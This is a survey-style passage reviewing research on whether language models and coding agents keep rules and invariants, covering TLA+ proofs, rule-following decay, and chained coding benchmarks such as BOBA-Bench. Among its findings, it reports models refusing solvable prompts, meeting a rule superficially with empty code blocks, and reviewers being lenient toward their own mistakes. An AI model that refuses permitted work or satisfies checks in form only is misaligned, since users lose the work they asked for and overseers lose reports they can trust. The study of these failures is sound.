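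The hardest case was a protocol that MongoDB, a database system, uses to elect a lead server while the set of servers is changing. The algorithm took 75 minutes to find the protocol's invariant, which had 15 clauses in addition to the safety requirement. Eight described single servers, and the algorithm found these quickly. Four described relationships between two servers. The last three concerned quorums, groups of servers large enough to make a decision. One of these requires that for any two servers s and t, every quorum of s contains a server that has either caught up with t's election term or received a newer configuration than s.

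A bad state shows only a few servers in one arrangement, and the model has to infer from it a rule about every possible quorum. Gemini 3 Flash failed on this protocol even with IC3's help. Checking was also difficult. A single query could take more than 400 seconds, whereas Frama-C had only five seconds for each condition in the short C programs.

The checks inside IC3 covered only small numbers of servers, so the researchers also proved that each invariant holds for any number. They used the proof system for TLA+, a language that describes a system by its possible states and steps. AI agents wrote most of these proofs, including one for the MongoDB protocol with more than 3,000 lines, none written directly by a person.

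Earlier models had been much worse at such proofs. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2025) tested six models on 26 proofs that a given invariant for a distributed protocol is inductive. A simple heuristic combined with conventional provers completed 10 of them without a language model. Models that wrote whole proofs completed between 0 and 4, and failed mostly because of errors in TLA+ syntax. When the models only split a claim into smaller claims and left the rest to the provers, they completed between 10 and 13, at most three more than the heuristic and provers did without a model.

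### Describing the system in the first place

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied a precise description of the program or protocol and the property to prove. Most large software has no such description, and writing one requires deciding which details matter. Two benchmarks test whether models can write one in TLA+, from prose or existing code.

In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models the comments from 26 existing specifications and had them write the specifications. With the best of four prompting methods, 8.6% of open-weight models' attempts passed TLC, a program that checks every reachable state of a small version of the system. GPT-5, tested with a different method, wrote syntactically valid specifications for all 26, but only 7 passed TLC.

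These scores are weak evidence of whether the models understood the systems. Under the other three methods, none of the open-weight models' attempts passed, and Bisharat and colleagues attribute nearly all of those failures to problems in the test environment, such as missing modules. Many of the remaining failures came from invalid configuration files. Only a few hundred TLA+ modules are public, so models have had little chance to learn TLA+ conventions. A pass doesn't prove understanding either, because a specification can be consistent and still describe the wrong system.

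*SysMoBench* comes closer to the question because it compares a model's description of a system with the running software. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) had models write TLA+ descriptions of eleven real systems from their source code. They then checked whether each description could reproduce recorded runs of the software and whether it satisfied invariants and other properties that the researchers had specified.

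Claude Sonnet 4 got a perfect score on the simplest system, a spinlock, which makes each part of a program wait its turn to use a shared resource. The models did much worse on Etcd's version of Raft, about 2,000 lines of code that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. When four models wrote a description directly from the code, only Claude Sonnet 4's was good enough to compare with the software, and it correctly reproduced 8% of the recorded kinds of action. Having the model translate the code statement by statement, with other software assembling the result, raised this to 15%. These models date from mid-2025, and Claude Opus 4.6's results on protocols suggest that newer ones would do better.

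Across the systems, the descriptions violated only 8.3% of the safety properties, which include the invariants and require that something bad never happens. They violated 41.9% of the liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Cheng and colleagues take the difference as a sign that models are weak at reasoning about time. But a description can satisfy an invariant by leaving out the behaviour that could break it, so the low rate of safety violations does not show that models are good at invariants. A web shop that never accepts an order, for example, will always keep the stock rule. The translated description of Etcd satisfied 92% of its required properties while reproducing only 15% of the system's actions.

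## Experiments on keeping many stated rules at once

In these experiments, a model has to follow written rules while doing another task, such as writing a program. It doesn't have to discover the rules itself. The experiments vary the number of rules, how long ago the model read them, and whether they require or forbid something.

### Programs built under structural rules

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, had agents write the same web service from scratch under different sets of rules. The service handles articles, comments and user profiles. Every prompt named a web framework, which is a library of ready-made code for building such services. At the baseline level the agent could otherwise design the program as it liked. Higher levels added one, two or all three of these rules:

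- Divide the code into four layers, each of which may depend only on the layer below it.
- Store the data in a particular database, either SQLite or PostgreSQL.
- Reach the database through a particular object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that presents database records as ordinary objects in the program.

The researchers ran 291 checks on the finished service and scanned its code for broken rules. A run that broke a rule scored zero. Eight combinations of model and harness passed more than half of the checks at the baseline, and their average score fell by 30 percentage points when all three rules applied.

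| Model | Harness | No structural rules | All three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | OpenHands | 95.6% | 78.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 88.6% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4% | 46.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | OpenHands | 73.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenHands | 65.8% | 52.2% |
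| GPT-5-mini | Mini-SWE-Agent | 51.7% | 23.7% |

To find the effect of each rule, Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed only in that rule. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19 points, SQLite by 14, and the four layers by 9. The ORM requirements lowered scores by about one point, which is within the margin of error.

The framework affected results as much as the rules did. Across three models and all levels, agents passed about 50% of the checks with Express, Koa and Flask, but only 25% with Django, 24% with FastAPI and 19% with Hono. Django and FastAPI rely heavily on implicit conventions, whereas Express, Koa and Flask require more explicit code. The ranking varied between models, however, and Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 63% with FastAPI in one harness.

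The agents mostly kept the rules, but their code worked correctly less often. Without the penalty for broken rules, scores still fell by an average of 28 points. Of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 194 failed runs, only 2 failed mainly because of a broken rule. In 71% of the failed runs, the service started but behaved incorrectly, most often because of faulty database queries or database errors. Part of the fall reflects a harder task, since requiring a database means the agent has to design tables and write correct queries.

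Some of these faults resemble the web shop's missing units. In about a tenth of Qwen3-Coder-Next's logic errors, a change appeared to succeed but later requests did not reflect it. No structural rule covered this kind of error. A program can check the layer rule one file at a time, as it can the shop's database rule, so the experiment provides little evidence about rules like the billing rule, which depend on chains of imports.

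### How compliance falls as rules are added

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured compliance more directly. Each prompt asked for a short text that followed k rules, with k between 1 and 12. The rules came from 36 types, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or using no digits, and ordinary programs checked them. Across 15 models, the average share of rules kept closely fits

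c(k) = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1).

Each added rule lowers the average to 92.2% of its previous value. For 12 rules, the formula gives 72.0% × 0.922^11, or about 29.5%. Vasileva fitted the curve to prompts with up to eight rules, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 points.

Few of the models were close to the average. The decay factor was 0.977 for Claude 4.7 Opus and 0.721 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The formula predicts that with 11 more rules, Claude would keep 77% of its single-rule rate and DeepSeek about 3%. Ten of the models levelled off above the predicted curve because they followed some easy rules almost as often when other rules were added.

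A system with several invariants needs all of them to hold at once. With eight rules, the models kept 41% of individual rules but satisfied all eight only 5.7% of the time. If every model had kept each rule independently with a probability of 0.41, the figure would have been 0.41^8, or 0.08%. The actual figure is higher partly because strong models and easy combinations of rules account for most of the successes. GPT-5.5 satisfied every rule more than half of the time with up to six rules, while 12 of the 15 models had fallen below half by three rules.

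Part of the decline comes from refusals and limits on output length rather than from trouble keeping track of rules. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on solvable prompts were refusals. When Vasileva allowed DeepSeek V4 Pro longer outputs, its decay factor rose from 0.730 to 0.877.

Compliance also depended on the type of rule. When the number of paragraphs was the only rule, models followed it every time, but across all prompts they followed it only 40% of the time. Compliance with a ban on a particular word fell much less, from 98% to 90%. A model can avoid a word one token at a time, whereas the number of paragraphs depends on the whole reply.

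A high score on a prohibition can be misleading, because the forbidden word may have been unlikely to appear anyway. *StateWise* (2026), which trains models to follow changing instructions, reports that its base model avoided the forbidden word about 95% of the time without any instruction.

Asking three models to check and revise their replies raised the number of rules they could handle by one or two at most. Asking for a plan first did not help. These results suggest that reminding models to check their work is not enough, at least for rules of this kind.

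### Prohibitions in long conversations

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested whether agents keep following rules throughout a long task. The agents investigated a simulated server fault. In the second turn, they read a policy with eight formatting rules, three requiring something and five forbidding something. At some point between turns 5 and 25, depending on the trial, a user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against the rules.

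The clearest results came from Mistral Large 3. This table shows how often it kept some of the rules with no extra material in its context.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Never use code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Never use bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |

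Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions fade while requirements persist is too broad for these data. The study covers 12 models but has results for individual rules from only four, and most of the fading is in one rule, the ban on bullet points. One of the four, Gemma 4 31B, kept nearly every rule throughout. Qwen 3.5 stopped following the ban, but it also often left out a required closing phrase, even at turn 5.

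A better explanation may be that a prohibition fades when it opposes something the model tends to do. Models have a stronger tendency to use bullet points in technical summaries than to use "however". A prohibition can also fail without a long conversation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that ask for a one-word answer and forbid the obvious word. It reports that forbidding the word made it more likely in 27% of the failures.

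This matters for invariants because many of them, including the database rule and the billing rule, are prohibitions on what the code may do. When an agent obeys a requirement, the required text appears in its output and makes it more likely to do the same next time, but obeying a prohibition leaves no such trace. Someone who checks each reply only for the incident number would also conclude that the agent was still following the policy, even if it had broken a prohibition. Gamage tested only formatting rules, so compliance with rules about code or confidential data may decline at a different rate.

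### Why models break rules they have read

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) found signs that rules interfere with one another in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Combining an output format, an assigned persona and urgent wording lowered the models' success on programming problems by 3 to 12 points more than the separate effects predicted. GPT-4.1 was resistant to the effect, and the reasoning model o3-mini did better when it had to use a structured format. The combined prompts were longer, which may account for some of the loss.

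In Vasileva's experiment, failures to keep different rules were nearly independent, except when two rules depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. Interference between rules therefore does not explain the general decline. A rule's position in the prompt also made little difference.

*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tested models on scheduling, seating and logic puzzles that gained new constraints every turn but always had a solution. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% at turn 1 to 40% at turn 10. Software recorded the constraints, and a solver checked both the record and the model's answer. The best method told the model what was wrong and let it retry. In 98% to 100% of the errors that remained with this method, the recorded constraints were consistent but the answer violated them. Kawada calls this forgetting,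 but task difficulty explains more of it. The method also gave the model the recorded constraints from earlier turns, and a seating plan that satisfies eleven constraints is harder to find than one that satisfies two.

There is good evidence that distance in the context also matters. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations. Accuracy fell by an average of 26% when the user gave one rule at the start, 38% when the user gave three at the start, and 63% when the user added the three over time. When the user replaced a rule, accuracy returned to its initial level even though the conversation was much longer by then. Length alone therefore does not prevent a model from following a recent instruction. But accuracy then fell faster than it had after the first turn, so length still had some effect.

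The effect of distance may depend partly on what fills the context, not only on the number of tokens. When Gamage added 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools to some conversations, models broke more rules. Gamage also gave two models neutral descriptions of similar length, and found that the added length accounted for 38% of the increase in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. Models may also be copying their own earlier violations, as in the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. Gamage's design cannot rule this out, because each model saw its own earlier replies.

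Training might also reward visible completion, such as a finished feature or a longer answer, more than compliance with rules that nobody checks. The most relevant evidence is from *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), in which seven models developed research proposals under 5 to 8 fixed constraints. Compliance fell slightly when the user only said "Continue", and about three times as far when the user asked for more novelty, a stronger design or another component. Human raters found a violation in 8% of proposals written in a single turn and 37% of those written in response to these requests.

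Kruthof's results show that a request for visible improvement can lead a model to break a rule, but they don't show that training causes this. Testing that explanation would require training otherwise identical models with and without rewards for keeping the rules. Vasileva did find that models sometimes satisfied a rule only superficially. When a prompt required code blocks, 82% of the passing replies contained empty ones.

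### Forgetting a rule or failing to see that it applies

Kruthof also asked the models to restate the constraints during the conversation, and they did so with 97% accuracy. Yet many of their final proposals departed from at least one constraint. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, this happened in 8% of GPT-5.4's runs under pressure and 93% of Llama-3.3-70B's. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rates ranged from 42% to 99% across models. The judges disagreed so much partly because most departures stretched a constraint without plainly breaking it.

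The models still had access to the constraints, since the original text was in the context window. But being able to restate a rule on request does not show that the model considered it while writing, because the request itself is a cue, and opportunistic reasoning depends on cues.

The web shop shows how to separate the possibilities. Suppose an agent writes the cancel function without restocking.

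1. Ask it to list the shop's rules. If it leaves out the stock rule, it has lost the rule.
2. If it lists the rule, have it write the function again with the rule repeated just before the request. If it now restocks, it had the rule available but did not use it.
3. If it still does not restock, ask how a cancellation changes the units in stock and on order. A wrong answer means that it does not see how the rule applies.

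Most of these experiments cannot detect the failure in the last step. A ban on bullet points applies to every reply, so the model never has to work out whether it is relevant. The stock rule, by contrast, doesn't mention cancellations or refunds, so the agent has to work out for itself that the rule applies to them. Kruthof's constraints are closer to this case, because a new component in a proposal can break a budget that the request doesn't mention.

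The experiments also leave out most of what happens when a system changes over time. A model that breaks a rule against bullet points in one reply can follow it in the next, but if five units go missing from stock records, the count stays wrong until someone corrects it, and later code may rely on it. Dente and colleagues' agents did have to produce a program whose data stayed consistent from one request to the next, but each agent built its program once and never had to modify it for new requirements.

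Rules can also change. If the shop starts selling goods it never stocks, the old stock rule no longer covers every order, and an agent that keeps applying it will make a different kind of mistake. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) tests, in conversations about code, whether a model still follows a rule after the user has withdrawn it. *StateWise* trains models on conversations in which users add, amend and withdraw rules, but these conversations last only four to eight turns and have at most three rules in force at once.

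## Benchmarks in which coding agents build on their own work

Most coding benchmarks, like Dente and colleagues' experiment, end before an agent has to build on its own code. The agent receives a human-written project and a single request, then submits a patch, a set of edits to the code. Software then runs hidden tests on the result. In SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, some tests check the new behaviour and others check that older behaviour still works.

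These tests can catch an agent that breaks something the developers had already tested. They can't show whether an invariant survives a series of changes, because each task involves only one. Suppose an agent adds the web shop's cancel button but doesn't make it restock the goods. The patch passes if no test compares the stock count with receipts. If the next request is for a page that warns staff when stock runs low, that page will give false warnings. A single-patch benchmark would miss this even if it included the warning page as a separate task, because the agent would start from the developers' version of the shop, in which cancelling an order restocks the goods.

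Chained benchmarks give an agent a series of requests and keep its code from one request to the next. After every change, they retest old behaviour, including behaviour the agent added.

### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta built BOBA-Bench from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects, which they cut into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. Each request is based on a point where the developers changed the code and its tests together. A language model wrote each request's specification from the developers' tests, without access to their code, and models from three different families had to rate it complete. Cuadron and Gupta kept a chain only if the developers' changes passed every test at every step.

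1. The agent starts a new conversation, which contains only the specification. It also receives the project as it left it after the previous request.
2. It edits the code, runs any tests it likes, and submits its work.
3. Separate software runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, but does not tell the agent the result.
4. The next request follows, whether or not the work was correct.

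Ten models made eight attempts at every chain. A chain counts as complete if the project passes all the hidden tests after request 20, even if the agent broke something along the way and later repaired it. On average, the models completed 51% of chains, but they completed only 39% without getting a request wrong or breaking a passing test along the way. The table shows seven of the ten models.

| Model | Chains complete | Complete with no failure on the way | Attempts that broke a passing test | Requests complete |
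|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 73.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 66.2% |

### How 95% becomes 39%

Cuadron and Gupta also report that the agents complete about 95% of requests when they start from sound code, compared with 66% to 84% within chains. Much of this difference comes from the scoring. Within a chain, a request counts as complete only if earlier tests that were already failing now pass too, so one unrepaired mistake counts against every later request. Across 55,545 requests, the agents left every test passing in 73%, left an old failure in place without causing a new one in 18%, and caused a new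 failure in only 9%.

The 39% figure follows from a similarly small error rate. By the horizon formula, an agent with a 39% chance of getting 20 requests in a row right gets each one right with probability 0.39^(1/20) ≈ 0.954. The average agent therefore fails about 4.6% of requests, or one in 22.

Cuadron and Gupta checked whether a constant error rate fits the data. They measured how often each model failed a request when nothing had gone wrong earlier in the chain, and used that rate to predict the model's share of clean chains. The predictions were all slightly too high, by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Every model failed at least as often in the last five requests as in the first five, but the increase was small. Failures did not jump suddenly at any particular length, which supports the view that long tasks fail because small errors add up.

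The errors, however, were concentrated in certain chains. On the first attempt, all ten models completed 46 of the chains, and none completed 44 others. If the models had failed independently, both numbers would have been below one. When two models both failed in a chain, they first failed at the same request 45% of the time. As in Pushkin and Abbé's puzzles, a few hard steps account for many of the failures.

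Some of those steps may be hard because of flaws in the benchmark. A language model that reran suspicious cases attributed 795 of the 4,787 new failures to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or contradicted it. But for 4,614 of these failures, another model or another attempt had passed the same request from a correct starting point, so very few of the requests were impossible.

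### What the agents break

In 44% of failed chains, the first failure included a regression, meaning that a previously passing test failed. Of these regressions, 85% broke a feature that the same agent had added earlier in the chain, typically three requests before. In 38.5% of first failures, the new feature passed all its own tests and only older behaviour broke, so a benchmark that tested only the new feature would have accepted the work.

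Cuadron and Gupta had a language model read the failures and label their causes. The most common cause of a first failure was that the agent carried out the request but also changed behaviour the request did not mention. The labels are rough, since two language models labelling an earlier sample agreed on the exact cause in only 55% of it.

One case comes from cleo, a library for writing command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels that a programmer places above a function. Some of them turned the function into a command even when used alone. Request 9 asked for all three to work together on one function. GPT-5.6, in a new conversation, noticed how the decorators worked and searched the project's history for a reason to preserve that behaviour. It saw that they dated from the latest change and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve".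 It then rewrote the decorators so that the ones that had created a command when used alone no longer did.

The new feature worked, and the tests visible to GPT-5.6 passed, apart from two existing, unrelated failures. But two hidden tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain. Although GPT-5.6 had looked beyond the current step and read the relevant code, it lacked the information that somebody had asked for the old behaviour. Half of the 24 graded attempts at this request preserved that behaviour, so an agent could succeed by being more cautious about changing working code.

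### An agent without memory

BOBA-Bench starts a new conversation for every request, so the agent has only the code to work from and no memory of earlier requests. A developer who wrote the decorators yesterday, by contrast, would remember why they worked as they did.

The agents also can't see the tests for earlier requests, which most real projects keep. In a side experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left those tests in the project. For the two models with reliable data, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points, whether people or the agent had written the code. These models already succeeded more than nine times in ten, so the gain eliminated a large share of their remaining failures. Some of the gain may have come from names and conventions in the old tests that helped with the new request.

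An earlier set of runs kept one conversation going through the whole chain. Four of the ten models were tested in both sets. The table compares how often these four completed all 20 requests without a failure on their first attempt.

| Model | One conversation for the chain | New conversation for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.7% | 36.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.1% | 36.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.2% | 32.9% |
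| GPT-5.6 | 43.9% | 32.5% |

This suggests that much of the failure in BOBA-Bench comes from missing information rather than an inability to reason about it. The comparison is only suggestive because Cuadron and Gupta did not design it to test memory, and the two sets of runs followed different protocols. Even with the whole conversation available, three of the four models failed at some point in about half or more of the chains.

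### Building on checked and unchecked code

An agent could fail a later request because its earlier code is hard to build on or because that code already contains a mistake. To separate these causes, Cuadron and Gupta had agents attempt the same request on two versions of a project, one written by people and one written by the agent, which retried until its code passed every test. Across eleven models, the success rate on the agent's own code averaged about one point lower than on human code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

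This comparison leaves out the projects that gave the agents the most trouble. Depending on the model, 40 to 64 of the 140 projects never yielded a suitable starting point.

In another experiment, five models continued from their own code after making a mistake they had not detected. Counting only the new request's own tests, they failed the next request 18 percentage points more often, on average, than after a request they had completed correctly. Requests that follow a mistake also tend to be harder, so Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' code.

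| Model | Failures starting from developers' code | Failures starting from the agent's uncorrected mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference could be due to chance for Fable 5, but it is clear for the other two. Mistakes also tended to last. Of the 12,401 tests that started to fail during a chain, only 27% ever passed again, and those usually did so within one or two requests.

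### Own tests, reviewers and other harnesses

The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but a passing run was little evidence that a submission was correct. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests for their own request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Agents tend to test what they wrote rather than what was requested.

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether models can catch mistakes missed by the agent that did the work. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 pieces of finished work, half correct and half wrong, and could write and run its own tests. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. These three were much more lenient towards their own mistakes. The test was hard because every wrong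 piece had already got past the agent that wrote it, so easier errors were under-represented.

More elaborate harnesses did not help either. Four models repeated 58 of the chains with Codex CLI, the OpenHands SDK and pi instead of the simple harness used in the main experiment. None of the twelve combinations of model and harness completed more chains than the same model did with the simple harness. Seven were statistically indistinguishable from it and five were worse.

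### One message that verification failed

Agents benefited more from an outside check that gave them one chance to repair their work before the next request whenever a hidden test failed. They received the old specification again and were told only that verification had failed. The average share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%, with gains ranging from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3. After a successful repair, the next request failed about as rarely as it did on code that had never been wrong.

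Repairs also increased the share of chains in which the agent broke a passing test, by 3 to 9 percentage points, because the agent had to work on code it had no memory of writing. Restarting the agent on the broken code without any message did not help, so the benefit of repairs came from the information in the message rather than from the restart.

Usually, though, the message did not lead to a repair, which suggests that agents lack more than a dependable check. In the runs that kept one conversation, agents repaired the mistake after the message in 29% to 45% of cases. With new conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 17% of its mistakes after the bare message and 45% when the message named the failing tests. Repeating the bare message up to four times raised the repair rate from 17% to only 29%. Agents therefore also need to know where they went wrong.

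An imperfect check can still help. In a trial with two models, rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered chain completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit.

### Code that becomes messier

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, studied how code can become harder to change while still passing its tests, for example because the agent keeps adding special cases to one long function. Their benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. The agent starts with an empty folder and extends its own program at each checkpoint, again without memory of earlier conversations. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose how to structure it. In one problem, a tool that searches Python code must later handle JavaScript and C++, then Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds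 Python's rules into the whole program at the start has to rewrite much of it later.

Orlanski and colleagues measure how far complexity has collected in a few functions, which they call structural erosion. They first give every function f a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f).

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function, and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose the web shop has one order function with 12 paths and 100 lines, and ten small functions with 2 paths and 9 lines each. The order function has a mass of 12 × √100 = 120 and each small function has a mass of 2 × √9 = 6, so erosion is 120/180, or 0.67.

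A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity during 75.5%. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects. It also rose about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' code as per sampled commit in the human projects. These two rates are only loosely comparable, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature and a commit may change only a few lines.

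None of the 15 agents solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the tests of the new features at 28.1% of checkpoints, so at nearly half of those, something older did not work.

These results do not show that messy code caused the failures. Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that told agents to avoid wordy and over-engineered code. It cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints where every test passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Most models' code started cleaner but still deteriorated at about the same rate. If erosion were the main cause of failure, cleaner code should have led to more success, although the prompt may have changed the agents' work in other ways.

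Two other benchmarks judge early decisions by how well later changes work. *SWE-CI* (2026) defines maintainability as whether future modifications to the code function correctly. SWE-Milestone, by Gangda Deng and colleagues (2026), has 98 graded milestones from seven projects. Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates on it fell from 80% to 38% when agents had to build on their own code. Cuadron and Gupta report that the best of 15 combinations of agent and model fully completed 13.4% of milestones. But an agent may score low late in such a sequence because the later tasks are harder, because its code is awkward to extend, or because it is building on its own earlier mistake.

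### Messy code or broken behaviour

Like Cuadron and Gupta, two studies from 2026 compare how well agents do the same task on human-written code and on agent-written code, but they reach different conclusions. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agents do worse on agent-written code even when that code passes its tests. Their framework, CodeThread, turns a task from an existing benchmark into two steps.

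1. The researchers delete the bodies of the functions that the task concerns, and an agent writes them again. They keep the result only if it passes all the tests of existing behaviour and does not already solve the original task.
2. The agent attempts the original task on its own version and, separately, on the developers' version.

The comparison covered four models on four benchmarks. Agents solved fewer tasks when building on their own code in 12 of the 16 combinations and more in three. The largest drop was 13.1 points. Each model had only one run per task, and some samples were very small. GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on one benchmark was a difference of two tasks out of 16.

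Patel and colleagues then analysed 405 cases in which only one of the two versions led to success. The length and complexity of the inherited code did not predict which version it was, but differences in how the agent's and developers' code handled invalid input or errors were a better predictor. For instance, the agent's function might return an empty value where the original reported an error. With such a difference, the odds that only the developers' version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. These differences explain only part of the gap, since a language model could connect them to the failing test in about a fifth of the cases it examined.

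The other study, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found no such disadvantage. It introduced SWE-Maintain, which has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third tasks twice, once on the developers' code and once on their own. With five agent systems and two models, this gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

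| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs | New task solved, compared with developers' code | New task solved and all earlier tests pass, compared with developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 points | −14.0 points |
| Some earlier tests fail | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | −1.4 points | +2.3 points |

Agents did about as well on their own earlier code as on the developers' code, provided their code had passed all earlier tests. When some tests already failed, agents almost never repaired them, and only 1.9% of those runs ended with every test passing. In one project, an agent's first change split some input into lines incorrectly. The agent solved the next task when it started from the developers' code but failed when it started from its own code, because it reused the faulty logic.

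The failure rates in SWE-Maintain and BOBA-Bench are not comparable. Two thirds of the starting points in SWE-Maintain were already broken, far more than in BOBA-Bench. The typical instruction in SWE-Maintain has 24 words, against 493 in BOBA-Bench, so the agent has to guess much more. The models tested also differ. The comparisons between human and agent code are more informative, because each one keeps the task and the agent the same.

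Differences in design could account for much of the disagreement between CodeThread and SWE-Maintain. In CodeThread, the follow-on task always concerns functions that the agent has just rewritten, so any small change in their behaviour is likely to matter. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks do not depend on the earlier ones. CodeThread also discards agent code that already solves the follow-on task, which may remove some of the best code. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the sample.

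The studies also treat unwritten conventions differently. Cuadron and Gupta removed 14 chains after seeing the results, because a model failed a hidden test when building on its own code but passed it when building on the developers' code. They reasoned that the test relied on details of the developers' code that were not in the specification. Pan and colleagues also checked that later instructions did not depend on such details. CodeThread has no similar filter, so an agent that handles errors in its own way can lose points for breaking an unwritten convention.

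Whether that is a fair test depends on what one wants to measure. Real projects are full of unwritten conventions, and the web shop's stock rule may be one of them. On this reading, all three studies suggest that the harm comes mainly from how the code behaves rather than from its untidiness. Their tests differ in how much of the relevant behaviour they cover. All three studies measure only how well agents build on the code, so people might still find the agents' code harder to maintain.

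*Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (Sagenschneider, 2026) provides further evidence against blaming structure. Claude Opus 4.8 made 60 successive changes to a small web application in two architectures, with 100 runs in total. In one architecture, each new business rule went into an existing function. In the other, built with a framework called OfficeFloor, each rule became a separate function. The version with more concentrated code did better on comprehension, cost and time, although SlopCodeBench counts such concentration as erosion. Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor, so this result runs against his interest.

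The agents in that experiment implemented each rule correctly at more than 99% of checkpoints, yet the share of checkpoints with every rule correct fell in most comparisons. If 60 independent rules were each correct at 99% of checkpoints, all 60 would be correct at only 55% of them.

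## Long-horizon benchmarks outside software maintenance

In the chained coding benchmarks, agents often broke features they had added a few requests earlier. Other benchmarks test whether agents have similar trouble with websites, databases, simulated companies and customers' bookings. Most of these benchmarks check only how a task ends, but an invariant has to hold after every change.

### Making short tasks longer

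Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened short tasks in stages to find where agents begin to fail. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating-system commands, database queries and a pair of simulated robot arms. They measure a task's length by its intrinsic horizon, H*, the smallest number of useful actions that completes it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an H* of eight, even if an agent repeats a failed click 50 times.

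For operating-system and database tasks, the researchers inserted steps that the agent could not skip, such as extra permission checks or filters. For websites and robots, they joined s independent tasks into one request, which has an intrinsic horizon of

H*(s) = H*₁ + … + H*ₛ + ε(s).

The last term counts the extra actions needed to manage several goals, such as checking that stacking some cubes has not displaced another object.

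GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet both got worse in every domain as tasks grew. Success rates held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very few extensions in website tasks and later in operating-system and database tasks. Robot tasks had the steepest decline.

| Model family | Short tasks | First extension | Second extension | Third extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
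| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Claude 4 | 96.3% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 3.7% |

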